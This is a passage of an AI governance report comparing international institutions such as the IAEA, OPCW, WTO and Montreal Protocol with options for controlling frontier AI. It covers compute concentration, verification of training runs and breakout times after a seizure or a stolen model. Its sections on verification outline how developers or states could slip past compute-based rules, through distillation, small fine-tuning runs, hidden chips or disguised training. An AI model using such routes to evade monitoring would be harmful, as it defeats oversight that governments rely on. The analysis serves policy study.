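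Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and doubts about the American commitment have revived the conditions under which Pleven made his proposal. Bankingnews' *European Army* (2026) reports that the idea of a common army is back under discussion and faces much the same national objections. The Council of the EU's *EU funding for defence* (2026) describes growing EU spending on defence research and industry, but the EU's authority over defence has grown more slowly. Van Lanschot (2026), in *A blueprint for a European Defence Union*, complains that NATO's European members spend almost €500 billion a year through 27 separate national efforts. If Rosato is right, a lasting American withdrawal should push France and Germany towards a common command, though so far each has kept control of its own army.

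## Where binding authority has arisen outside Europe

European institutions grew among a few similar democracies under American protection. A body with authority over frontier AI would have to include rivals, so worldwide organisations may be closer precedents. Political scientists have scored the authority of dozens of them, and the scores show how unusual Europe is. The histories of seven regimes show how binding authority began without Europe's advantages and how strong states later responded.

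### What the measurements show

The largest dataset, *International authority*, covers 76 organisations from 1950 to 2019. *Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe and Marks, 2016) sets out 34 questions about an organisation's written rules, and the answers yield 57 to 134 observations per organisation per year.

Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017), in *From Scoring to Aggregation*, combine their answers about each organisation into one score for delegation and one for pooling, each between 0 and 1. They cover six kinds of decision: admitting members, suspending them, changing the constitution, setting the budget, dealing with members who don't pay, and making policy. For delegation, they ask whether the bodies that propose decisions are independent of governments and to what degree, whether an independent body has to approve decisions, and how strong the organisation's court is. A secretariat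 whose officials swear to take no orders from governments counts as 1, and a committee of diplomats instructed by their governments counts as 0.

The pooling score starts at 0 if each government decides for itself, 0.33 for consensus, 0.66 for a supermajority and 1 for a simple majority. It then falls if governments can avoid being bound by the result. A council that adopts safety rules by a two-thirds majority but lets members opt out has a policy score of 0.66 × 0.75, or about 0.5. A council whose members must all agree, and cannot opt out afterwards, scores 0.33. Neither council can impose a rule on an unwilling state, so a high pooling score does not guarantee a place at level 5 of the six-level scale.

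Among the 51 organisations that existed throughout 1975–2010, average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and average pooling from 0.29 to 0.35. The increase in delegation is about what an organisation would gain by replacing occasional arbitration with a permanent tribunal that hears private parties and can authorise retaliation. Most of each increase came after 1992.

The EU is far above these averages and has the most delegation in the data, where the highest score is 0.65. Zürn, Tokhi and Binder (2021), in *The International Authority Database*, scored 34 organisations on a different measure, which gives a body zero if it lacks either independence from its members or the means to bind them. In 2010 the EU scored 0.70, the UN 0.62 and the average organisation 0.27. NATO scored low because its decisions are binding but need every member's agreement. All three security organisations in the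 sample were in the bottom quarter. Governments had also given up much less control over monitoring (0.14) and enforcement (0.17) than over setting agendas (0.45), and a body that policed frontier AI would have to monitor and enforce.

Hooghe and colleagues found that high pooling mostly dates from an organisation's founding. Among the third of organisations with the most pooling, only the World Health Organization (WHO), an African trade bloc and the Arab League changed much. The most dramatic exception below that group is a body for international rail transport, whose pooling score rose from 0.04 in 1950 to 0.54 in 2010. Average delegation rose more steeply than pooling, but organisations that already had a lot of delegation were no more likely to gain more, which is evidence against the idea that authority builds on itself.

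Regional organisations fit Haas's theory better. Lenz, Ceka and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering cooperation*, report that average delegation in 20 of them rose from 0.14 in 1975 to 0.29 in 2019, though growth slowed in the last decade. They attribute differences between the organisations to their founding treaties. The North American Free Trade Agreement had a fixed goal, and its institutions hardly changed in thirty years. Mercosur, a South American bloc founded at about the same time, aimed at an ever closer union of peoples and reformed its institutions eight times, adding a tribunal and a parliament. An open-ended treaty lets governments take on new subjects without renegotiating its purpose, and the extra work creates a demand for independent officials and judges. *Institutional pioneers in world politics* reports that other regional bodies followed the EU's increases in delegation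 only where their own treaties were open-ended.

Governments that already want deep cooperation may be the ones that choose open-ended language, so the wording may be as much a result of cooperation as a cause. It is also an option mainly for like-minded neighbours. According to Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A Theory of International Organization*, states tend either to build organisations with a broad remit and a few members who feel some community, or to give a diverse membership one precisely defined task. A worldwide AI body would almost certainly be the second kind, which depends more on what its founders write down. However, formal rules do not capture all growth. *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations* finds that tasks, money and staff changed considerably in every organisation it examined, even though many founding contracts stayed the same.

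### Orders with five exemptions

The League of Nations needed unanimity for most decisions, and each government judged for itself whether to apply sanctions. The designers of the UN wanted a Security Council that could give orders, and Article 25 of the Charter commits members to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions.

The great powers would not accept binding authority over themselves. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the veto at Yalta in February 1945, and smaller countries attacked it at the San Francisco conference that spring. Tom Connally, an American senator, told them that if they defeated the veto they would also be tearing up the Charter, and he ripped up a draft to make the point. The smaller countries gave in because a UN without the great powers looked worse to them than one with the veto.

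The Council's authority was thus at level 5 from the beginning, but the Council rarely used it during the Cold War. Before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council had imposed mandatory sanctions only on Rhodesia and South Africa. In three of the four resolutions between 1985 and 1999 that explicitly invoked Article 25, the Council told Iraq to comply. The great powers' agreement after 1990 didn't last. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* counts 293 vetoes since 1946, 120 of them Soviet or Russian. In 2024 vetoes defeated seven draft resolutions, the most since 1986, according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

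In one case the Council agreed in advance to sanctions whose return no permanent member could veto. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The resolution endorsing the deal provided that the old UN sanctions would return thirty days after a party complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. Russia and China, which had accepted the mechanism in 2015, could not stop the sanctions returning in September, but both declared the result void.

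### Inspectors

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and he asked for much less than Baruch had. The IAEA opened in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology and check that countries did not use its help to make weapons. Its early safeguards covered particular reactors and shipments. The NPT, in force since 1970, widened them by requiring every party without nuclear weapons to place all its nuclear material under inspection.

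Inspectors still looked mainly at what governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they found that Iraq had run a large secret bomb programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, under which a state supplies much more information and admits inspectors at short notice to places it has not declared as nuclear sites. About 140 states have brought it into force.

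Of the worldwide cases, the International Atomic Energy Agency comes closest to what functionalists hope for. It began with a small practical job, and governments strengthened its system when it failed. But each government had to consent to each step, so safeguards remain at level 4 after almost seventy years. Brazil and Egypt have declined the Additional Protocol, and the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises need only open the civilian plants they choose. The agency scores near the top for pooling in Hooghe and colleagues' data, partly because a two-thirds majority can suspend a member, but that threat means little to a government prepared to leave, as North Korea did in 1994.

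Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the IAEA inspects and reports but cannot punish. It found Iran in breach of its obligations in the 2000s and sent the case to the Security Council, whose sanctions helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States left the deal in 2018, though the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

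Governments banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925, after the gas attacks of the First World War, but created no inspectorate. Iraq's gas attacks on Iran and on its own Kurdish population in the 1980s revived the subject, and the end of the Cold War made a full ban possible. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids all its members, including the superpowers, to possess such weapons, and it also created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Russia and the United States had declared most of the world's stocks, and both destroyed what they had declared under international inspection, finishing in July 2023. The two countries had already scrapped a whole class of missiles under a 1987 treaty, but under that treaty they inspected each other.

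The treaty also restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. American chemical companies expected to lose about $600 million a year in sales if the Senate refused to ratify, so they lobbied for the treaty. This was a kind of political spillover, although the companies were trying to protect their sales rather than strengthen the inspectorate.

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one anywhere on another's territory at twelve hours' notice, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it. No government asked for one in the treaty's first quarter-century. During that time, the United States passed a law letting its president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds, which the treaty does not allow.

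Syria joined the OPCW in 2013, under threat of American attack, and went on using chemical weapons. Russia vetoed an extension of the UN inquiry that was assigning blame. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name the perpetrators itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The 2018 vote gave an international body a new power despite opposition from Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council. But it was a power to publish findings, and Russia could still block Security Council sanctions. Wasil notes that the OPCW opened no official investigation into the American finding in 2024 that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine.

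### Air safety and the ozone layer

Governments met in Chicago in late 1944 to organise postwar civil aviation. Australia and New Zealand wanted an international authority to own and run the airlines on the main world routes. Britain wanted one to allocate routes and limit the number of flights. The United States, which had most of the long-range aircraft, wanted neither. The conference left commercial questions to agreements between pairs of countries and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) mainly to handle technical ones.

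ICAO's Council of governments adopts standards for aircraft, pilots and airports by a two-thirds majority. A state that can't or won't comply with a standard has to notify ICAO of the difference and is then exempt from it. This opt-out puts the standards at level 4, despite a pooling score among the highest in the data. Over the high seas, where no state has sovereignty, the rules of the air apply to everyone with no opt-out, which is level 5.

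A country can opt out of an ICAO standard, but other countries need not recognise its certificates if they fall below ICAO's minimum. An airline from a country with lax oversight may lose the right to fly to rich countries. The opt-out may also have persuaded the United States to join ICAO. It never ratified the earlier Paris convention of 1919, under which a three-quarters vote could change the technical rules for all members.

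The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by limiting chemicals such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It followed a 1985 convention that contained almost no obligations. Adding a new chemical to the list requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. For chemicals already on the list, two-thirds of the parties can vote to tighten the limits, and the new limits bind every party a few months later, including those that voted against them. Since 1990 the two-thirds has had to include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties.

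That is level 5 with no veto, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China all accepted it. Parties used the procedure in 1990 to turn a 50 per cent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 to bring the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. They have always reached consensus without needing a vote, so nobody knows what a great power would do if it lost one.

The voting rule had little to do with why agreement was fairly easy. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Parties could not trade in the listed chemicals with non-parties, and a fund paid poorer countries' costs from 1990. The clause also allows the majority only to tighten limits on substances that every party has already agreed to control.

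### The trade court and the seabed

Governments finished a charter for an International Trade Organization in 1948, but the US Congress never approved it. A provisional tariff agreement, the GATT, survived. Its members set up panels to judge disputes, but a ruling needed consensus, so the losing country could block it.

In 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ended the losing government's power to block a ruling. Its members adopt a ruling automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. In exchange, losing governments gained the right to appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven judges. The United States had pressed for rulings that losers couldn't block, and other governments hoped that a court would stop it from punishing trading partners on its own judgement. These changes came in a package with new rules on farming, services and patents, which members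 had to accept or reject as a whole.

For a time, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body bound great powers. In 2003 it ruled against American steel tariffs, and the EU prepared to retaliate against more than $2 billion of American exports. President Bush lifted the tariffs, which American steel users also disliked. China ended its export quotas on rare earth metals in 2015 after losing a case. Then the United States, which complained that the judges were making new law, refused to approve replacements as their terms ended, and the Biden administration continued to refuse. In December 2019 the Appellate Body no longer had the three members it needed to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can now prevent the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because no one can hear the appeal. The EU, China and others agreed on a substitute for appeals among themselves, but the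 United States has not joined it.

The International Seabed Authority is the existing body closest to what Baruch proposed for uranium. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, suggested treating the deep ocean floor beyond national limits as the common heritage of mankind. Many people then expected a rush to collect its metal-rich nodules. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, gave the Authority control of all mining in that area. The Authority would have its own mining company, the Enterprise, and private companies would have to offer it their technology and hand over half of each site they explored. A later conference could rewrite the system by a three-quarters vote and bind states that disagreed.

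The United States voted against the convention, and most other industrial countries stayed out. By 1994 it was about to take effect, and nearly all the countries able to mine the seabed were still outside it. Governments therefore negotiated a second agreement, which dropped the forced transfer of technology, the limits on production and the three-quarters vote. It postponed the Enterprise and reserved a Council seat for the world's largest economy. Germany, Japan and Britain then joined. The United States signed the new agreement but has never ratified it, and its reserved seat is empty. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law.

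The Authority still has level 6 powers over companies from member countries, and those companies need a contract with it to explore or mine. It has issued about thirty exploration contracts. For most of its existence there has been no industry for it to govern, so its authority has required strong states to give up very little.

### Seven routes compared

| Case | How it began | Trigger | Level | Way out for members | Great power bound against its will? | Has it lasted? |
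| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security Council | Package, 1945 | World war | 5 | None, but five states have vetoes | Once on paper, over Iran in 2025 | Yes, often blocked |
| IAEA safeguards | Step by step, 1957–97 | Fear of the spread of bombs; Iraq in 1991 | 4 | Refuse the Additional Protocol, or leave the NPT | No | Yes, with North Korea lost |
| Chemical weapons | Package, 1993 | Iraqi gas attacks; end of the Cold War | 4, and 5 for some votes | Leave the treaty | Russia outvoted in 2018 | Yes |
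| Ozone | Small package, then votes to tighten | Scientific alarm | 5 for existing chemicals | None for those, short of leaving | No vote yet held | Yes |
| WTO appeals | Package, 1995 | None; a trade bargain | 5 | None, short of leaving | Yes, the United States and China | No, ended in 2019 |
| Seabed | Package, 1982, cut back in 1994 | Hope of mineral wealth | 6 over members' firms | Leave the convention | No, the United States stayed out | Yes, in reduced form |
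| Aviation | Package, 1944 | End of the war | 4, and 5 over the high seas | Notify a difference | No | Yes |

Five of the seven had most of their legal authority when they opened, which fits the finding that high pooling dates from the founding. The ozone regime is a partial exception, because its limits grew much stricter, but through a voting rule in the original text. IAEA safeguards are a full exception, and the one case in which authority never rose above level 4. The founding package need not be comprehensive, however. ICAO succeeded after governments rejected plans for an international airline, and the seabed regime attracted most industrial countries only after losing its most ambitious parts. The most successful founders wrote strong rules for a narrow subject, as the Coal and Steel Community's founders did.

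Great powers were overruled in three of the cases, but only the WTO got them to change their conduct. Russia did not accept the OPCW's new power to assign blame, and Russia and China disregard the reimposed sanctions on Iran. All three bodies could act without the losing state's agreement. For WTO rulings, the Iran sanctions and challenge inspections, the founders also reversed the default, so that action went ahead unless nearly everyone, or a body open to veto, stopped it. This is probably the most useful device in the record for designers who want to bind a powerful state, because the state has to consent only once, before it knows which cases it will lose. It does not prevent the state from later disobeying or refusing to appoint the judges.

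States rarely formally leave international organisations. Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization* reports 387 withdrawals up to 2022, from only 17 per cent of organisations, with no acceleration in the last ten to fifteen years. The United States never left the WTO, and it could do more damage as a member. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the second Trump administration as mixing disengagement, disruption and substitution in its dealings with international bodies, and considers the usual account of simple repudiation incomplete.

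### Does binding authority need a crisis?

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, writes that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". He attributes the League of Nations to the First World War, the UN to the Second, the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the norm against chemical weapons to trench warfare. Applied to AI, the claim would mean that international institutions will change little until a disaster occurs.

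Of the seven regimes, only the Security Council and ICAO came directly from a catastrophe. No catastrophe prompted the WTO or the Seabed Authority, and the other three fall in between. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima. The chemical weapons inspectorate began work nearly eighty years after the First World War, when the danger of a superpower war was falling. The ozone negotiators acted on a forecast of harm and largely set aside the newly discovered hole over Antarctica because scientists had not yet established its cause. Chesterman himself mentions the Montreal Protocol as an example of swift action.

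The average authority of international institutions rose fastest in the calm after the Cold War. If crises were the main cause, it should have risen more in the 1950s and early 1960s, the years of the Korean War, the Suez crisis and the Cuban missile crisis.

Many crises have produced little authority. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, governments adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping each other afterwards. Even now, no international body can close an unsafe reactor. The financial crash of 2008 led to the Financial Stability Board, whose standards are voluntary. After Covid killed millions of people, governments adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025 that gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations.

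Crises do make governments move quickly and look at texts they would otherwise ignore, but how much authority governments then create depends on whether the strongest states want it and what those states can exempt themselves from. In 1945 the victors agreed on a lot and could write the rules for everyone else. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of lessons for AI from older institutions, observes that formal treaty commitments were more likely to gain support when ICAO began than they are now. Faude and Karlsrud (2025), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Global Governance in Hard Times*, ask whether present conditions, including shifts in power between states, will bring innovation or decline. If an AI disaster happened, governments would be much less united than they were at the San Francisco conference.

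### The cases that never began

All these patterns leave out institutions that were proposed but never opened, such as Baruch's authority. Zürn and colleagues sampled only organisations active in 2012, and deliberately included well-known ones in some groups. *International authority* covers neither the OPCW nor the Montreal Protocol. Anyone who studies only the bodies that opened could conclude that packages work, even though most packages may never have got past the draft stage.

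Some failures are useful to compare with similar attempts that succeeded. Like the WTO, the International Trade Organization was a package, but it failed in Congress. The WTO passed 46 years later, after governments had gained experience with the smaller GATT. The gradual approach deserves credit here, since governments learned from the panels how blocked rulings harmed them. The Moon Agreement of 1979 applied the idea of common heritage to the Moon's resources. Fewer than twenty states joined, and none of them could send people into space by itself.

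Biological weapons are the best comparison. Governments banned them in 1972 without providing for inspections, and from 1995 to 2001 they negotiated an inspection system much like the OPCW's. Many of the same states took part in the same decade, with the same example to follow. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and defensive research.

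Chemical arsenals ran to thousands of tonnes and needed factories and depots, while a germ weapon can start from a vial in a laboratory that also makes vaccines. Inspectors looking for germ weapons would have needed far more access than chemical inspectors, and to places that governments were more anxious to protect. The Baruch negotiators had faced the same difficulty over uranium, and neither a crisis nor a better voting rule would have removed it.

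## Whether AI can be controlled like uranium or pooled like coal

Governments agreed on inspections for chemical weapons but not for biological ones, partly because chemical weapons are easier to find. The physical and commercial features of frontier AI could likewise make an AI authority easier or harder to build than the uranium authority Baruch proposed or the coal and steel authority six governments created.

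### Six properties

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics usually object that the two technologies are too different. The AI Frontiers article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, for example, argues that because AI is a general-purpose technology, the comparison raises false hopes of stopping models from spreading and draws attention to weapons at the expense of the economy. Hatz answers that the differences can be instructive, because it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Coal and steel make a good second comparison because they were also used in almost everything.

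The uranium and AI columns below draw partly on Zaidi and Dafoe's list of the main ways AI differs from early nuclear technology.

| Property | Uranium in 1946 | Coal and steel in 1951 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A scarce input that somebody can count | Ore, which planners wrongly thought was rare | Tonnes of output, which firms already recorded | Advanced chips from a handful of makers |
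| Visibility of violations | Large plants and test explosions are hard to hide | Competitors notice illegal prices and subsidies | Large data centres are visible, but what their chips are doing is not |
| Time from breach to harm | About a year from a seized plant | Years, and the harm is mostly commercial | Anything from days to years |
| Ownership | Mostly governments | Companies, some of them state-owned | Companies |
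| Civilian value | Uncertain | Very large | Very large |
| Does the strategic advantage level off? | Yes, once both sides can survive an attack and strike back | Largely, since extra steel brings no sudden victory | No sign of it so far |

AI most resembles coal in its ownership and civilian value. That gives an AI authority something to offer, as the coal pool offered French and German steelmakers access to a common market. Baruch could offer little comparable because nobody yet knew whether atomic power would be profitable. But AI's high civilian value would also make a ban economically damaging, and Zaidi and Dafoe think controlling the nuclear supply chain would disrupt industry less than equivalent controls on AI.

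Pooling coal and steel also served as a kind of inspection. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, recalled Schuman telling him that rearmament always showed up first in rising output of coal, iron and steel, so a common authority would let each country notice the early signs. This worked because the Community covered every mine and steelworks in its six members. A joint AI laboratory would let its members see the work done there, but not any frontier projects that other members kept at home.

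The hardest obstacle to limiting AI is that it shows no plateau like the one that helped the superpowers agree to limit their missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The superpowers gave up chemical weapons, for instance, but they still had nuclear ones. Frontier AI has no such substitute, and a government that accepted a cap would give up an advantage of unknown size.

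Some of the differences that Zaidi and Dafoe listed in 2021 have shrunk. They described AI as more international and public than atomic research, but the leading companies now publish much less about how they train their models. They also thought that the interests of today's great powers were less opposed than those of the United States and the Soviet Union, but American controls on chip exports to China began in 2022.

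### Who holds the compute

Most proposals would control chips, because nobody can count algorithms or ideas. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the institute's newer figures by country. The United States has acquired 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022, and 78 per cent of that added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips but only 10 per cent of the compute, so its average chip has roughly half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

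Five companies control most of the world's compute, whereas the High Authority supervised hundreds of coal and steel firms. All five are American, so a single US law could regulate that compute without a treaty, and no international body could regulate it without American consent.

The companies that own the computers used for AI are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computers from cloud companies, while Google rents much of its own capacity to others. A regulator could therefore get information about AI developers from the cloud companies, which already keep billing records.

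Inspectors stationed at every very large AI data centre would still miss most of the world's AI chips. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 such sites, running or under construction in July 2026, would together have the capacity of about 12 million H100 chips, equal to about 27 per cent of the compute then in use worldwide. China has three of the 60 largest.

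### How a compute rule weakens

A rule based on compute works best when dangerous models need a lot of it. As noted earlier, Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At these rates, the world's chips could train about ten times as many models of a given ability after one year, and nearly a thousand times as many after three.

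A rule for the largest training runs can keep working if the worry is that one country will pull far ahead, because the leaders will still need enormous data centres. If the worry is that anyone with a model of a certain ability could cause a disaster, the rule loses force every year.

Developers can also get better models without a large training run. Samar Ansari, a computer engineer, describes the main ways in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, so a developer could adapt a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP with under 10²³. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The large model might exceed the legal threshold, but if its owner never released it, a rule for released products would apply only to the small one. A model can also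 become more capable by using more computation for each answer, which no limit on training covers.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of this, but would increasingly burden universities and ordinary businesses. Training may also become less concentrated. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on computers spread across continents, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with those used for the most advanced models.

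Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect. Prospectors kept finding new ore after 1946, whereas advanced chips have to be manufactured. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced AI processors. A government that wanted to stop the supply would need to monitor very few sites. China is spending heavily to end its dependence on these companies, so this advantage may be temporary.

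### What inspectors could check today

Political scientists who study arms control distinguish two features that make a technology hard to inspect. Outsiders may be unable to tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and armies and businesses may use it so widely that inspecting it would also reveal a lot about everything around it.

Rockets illustrate the first feature. In 1964 the United States wanted to inspect Soviet space-launch sites as well as missile sites because the two looked alike, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos while space rockets stood on open pads, and American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Satellites became harder to tell apart by purpose as they took on more jobs, since a spacecraft able to repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989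 failed. It is also hard to tell a civilian nuclear plant from a military one, but nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so governments could let inspectors in without exposing much else.

AI is difficult in both respects, because the same model can write software for a hospital or a missile, and governments are putting AI into almost everything they do. This suggests that a treaty on military AI software would fail, as the satellite talks did. Advocates of verification reply that inspectors should inspect data centres instead, which are physical places with a measurable supply of chips and electricity.

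In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimate what states could check now and after five years of serious effort. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training across many small sites and that spy agencies will use AI for secret work.

| Agreement | Checkable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
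| --- | --- | --- |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the giver can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to an AI emergency on computers | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very little | To a limited extent |

The pooling entry supports the coal model, and Harack and colleagues cite the Coal and Steel Community as a precedent that touched core state interests. Members of a joint institution normally receive enough information to check that nobody is misusing their contributions, which is much easier than proving that nobody is training a forbidden model elsewhere.

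Harack and colleagues describe a way to check a data centre without exposing its secrets, the problem that divided the Baruch negotiators. If China wanted to check an American training run, the American computers would turn each batch of code, data and results into a short string of characters, called a hash, and send it to China. China could not work out the contents from the hash, but the hash would no longer match if anyone altered them. Later, the American side would load the originals into a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded. Computers there would confirm that the originals matched the hashes, run China's tests on them and tell China only whether the run broke the rules, so China would never see the model.

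Some recent chips already have security features that could produce such codes. The alternative is to put purpose-built recording equipment on the network around the chips. Harack and colleagues think this equipment might take as little as several months to design, build and install, but say the cost and difficulty of doing so at scale are unknown. New features inside the chips would take years and be harder to trust, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

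The simplest ways to verify an AI agreement need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that physical inspections to locate chips could begin immediately if governments gave access to data centres. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms and finds that cloud records, electricity monitoring and visits by inspectors are ready now, while the tools that a worldwide treaty needs most, such as meters inside chips and mathematical proof of what a training run did, still require research. Software can recognise AI training from a computer's activity with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to disguise the work.

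Inspecting models is harder than counting chips. MIRI notes that researchers' ability to test what models can do still lags behind the models, and that existing chips may not be secure enough for such tests if a well-resourced state wants to interfere. An inspector might therefore confirm that a company stayed within its compute limit but be unable to tell whether the resulting model was safe.

All these methods assume that inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three jobs: policing the chips already under supervision, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They think that as dangerous training needs less compute, the first two jobs will stay feasible but finding hidden chips will not. Large data centres can mostly be detected from space and by their power use, but small ones look like other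 commercial buildings. Researchers can use public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but they seldom publish their results.

Suspected violations also have to lead to inspections. Governments have been unwilling to demand the challenge inspections that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, especially against a country with a powerful ally. Under a proposal from Uppsala University (2026), a network would monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services, and anomalies would trigger inspections automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. A great power could still turn the inspectors away, but it would have to do so itself, and others could respond.

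### A seized plant and a copied model

Baruch thought that seizing an international plant would cut the time a country needed to build a bomb from several years to twelve months. A rough calculation gives comparable times for AI.

Suppose a state seizes a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which perhaps 40 per cent are useful in a real training run. The site would then do 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, larger than any Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow, would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

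| What the state has | What it still has to do | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No atomic plant, in 1946 | Find uranium, build plants and make a bomb | Several years |
| A seized uranium plant | Produce the material and build a bomb | About 12 months |
| A seized data centre without a model | Train a new model with 10²⁶ FLOP | About 29 days |
| A seized data centre with that model on it | Adapt the model, using 1 per cent of the original compute | About 7 hours |
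| A stolen copy of the model | Transfer the file and find chips to run it on | About half an hour for a 2-terabyte file on a fast connection, plus the search for chips |

The 29-day estimate applies only if the state already has the code, the data and experienced engineers. Without them, it could need a year or more and might never catch up. For a very large training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same site would need about nine and a half months, close to Baruch's figure.

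How quickly a state could do harm with a stolen model also depends on the use. It might launch cyberattacks within days, but designing a new weapon would still require laboratories and factories, and turning a lead in AI into military dominance could take years. The thief might gain little if its rivals had models just as good. But nobody can reliably take back a copied file, whereas a seized data centre stays where it is and depends on outside electricity and spare parts.

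The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants' case for spreading dangerous plants among countries relied on about a year's warning after a seizure. That case is weaker for an international AI laboratory with sites in several countries, which could not count on a year's warning and might have none if someone copied its best model. Its designers would have to put most of their effort into preventing a breach, for example by guarding the model files and requiring several governments' digital keys to start a run. Penalties that a council votes on afterwards would matter less than they did in Baruch's plan.

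### Whether there is time

The argument from time is that international authority grows too slowly for AI. Europe's common market took 29 years to make majority voting routine. Forty-four years passed between Eisenhower's proposal for an atomic agency and the Additional Protocol, and 72 years between the ban on using chemical weapons and the creation of an inspectorate. The fast cases mostly covered narrow subjects. The Coal and Steel Community opened about two years after Schuman proposed it, and governments moved from a vague convention on the ozone layer to a protocol with binding votes in two years.

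Forecasts of AI progress vary widely. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports a combined forecast of a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that what he calls powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026.

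The 2047 date would leave 21 years. That is ample time to set up an institution like the Coal and Steel Community but too little for the IAEA's route, which would end around 2070 if it began now. If the earliest forecasts are right, even two years is too long. The forecasts are also unstable, since the same survey put the 50 per cent date at 2060 a year earlier. The forecast dates are also too late as deadlines in one respect, because an AI system could be dangerous long before it surpassed people at everything.

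The technology would add further delay. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work started at the beginning of 2027, they would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then chip manufacturing may be less concentrated, which would make it harder to put the meters into every new chip.

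Incrementalists reply that partial controls can be ready much sooner. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests, based on the Baruch Plan's failure, that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. For AI, governments could start with a chip register and physical inspections while engineers build better tools.

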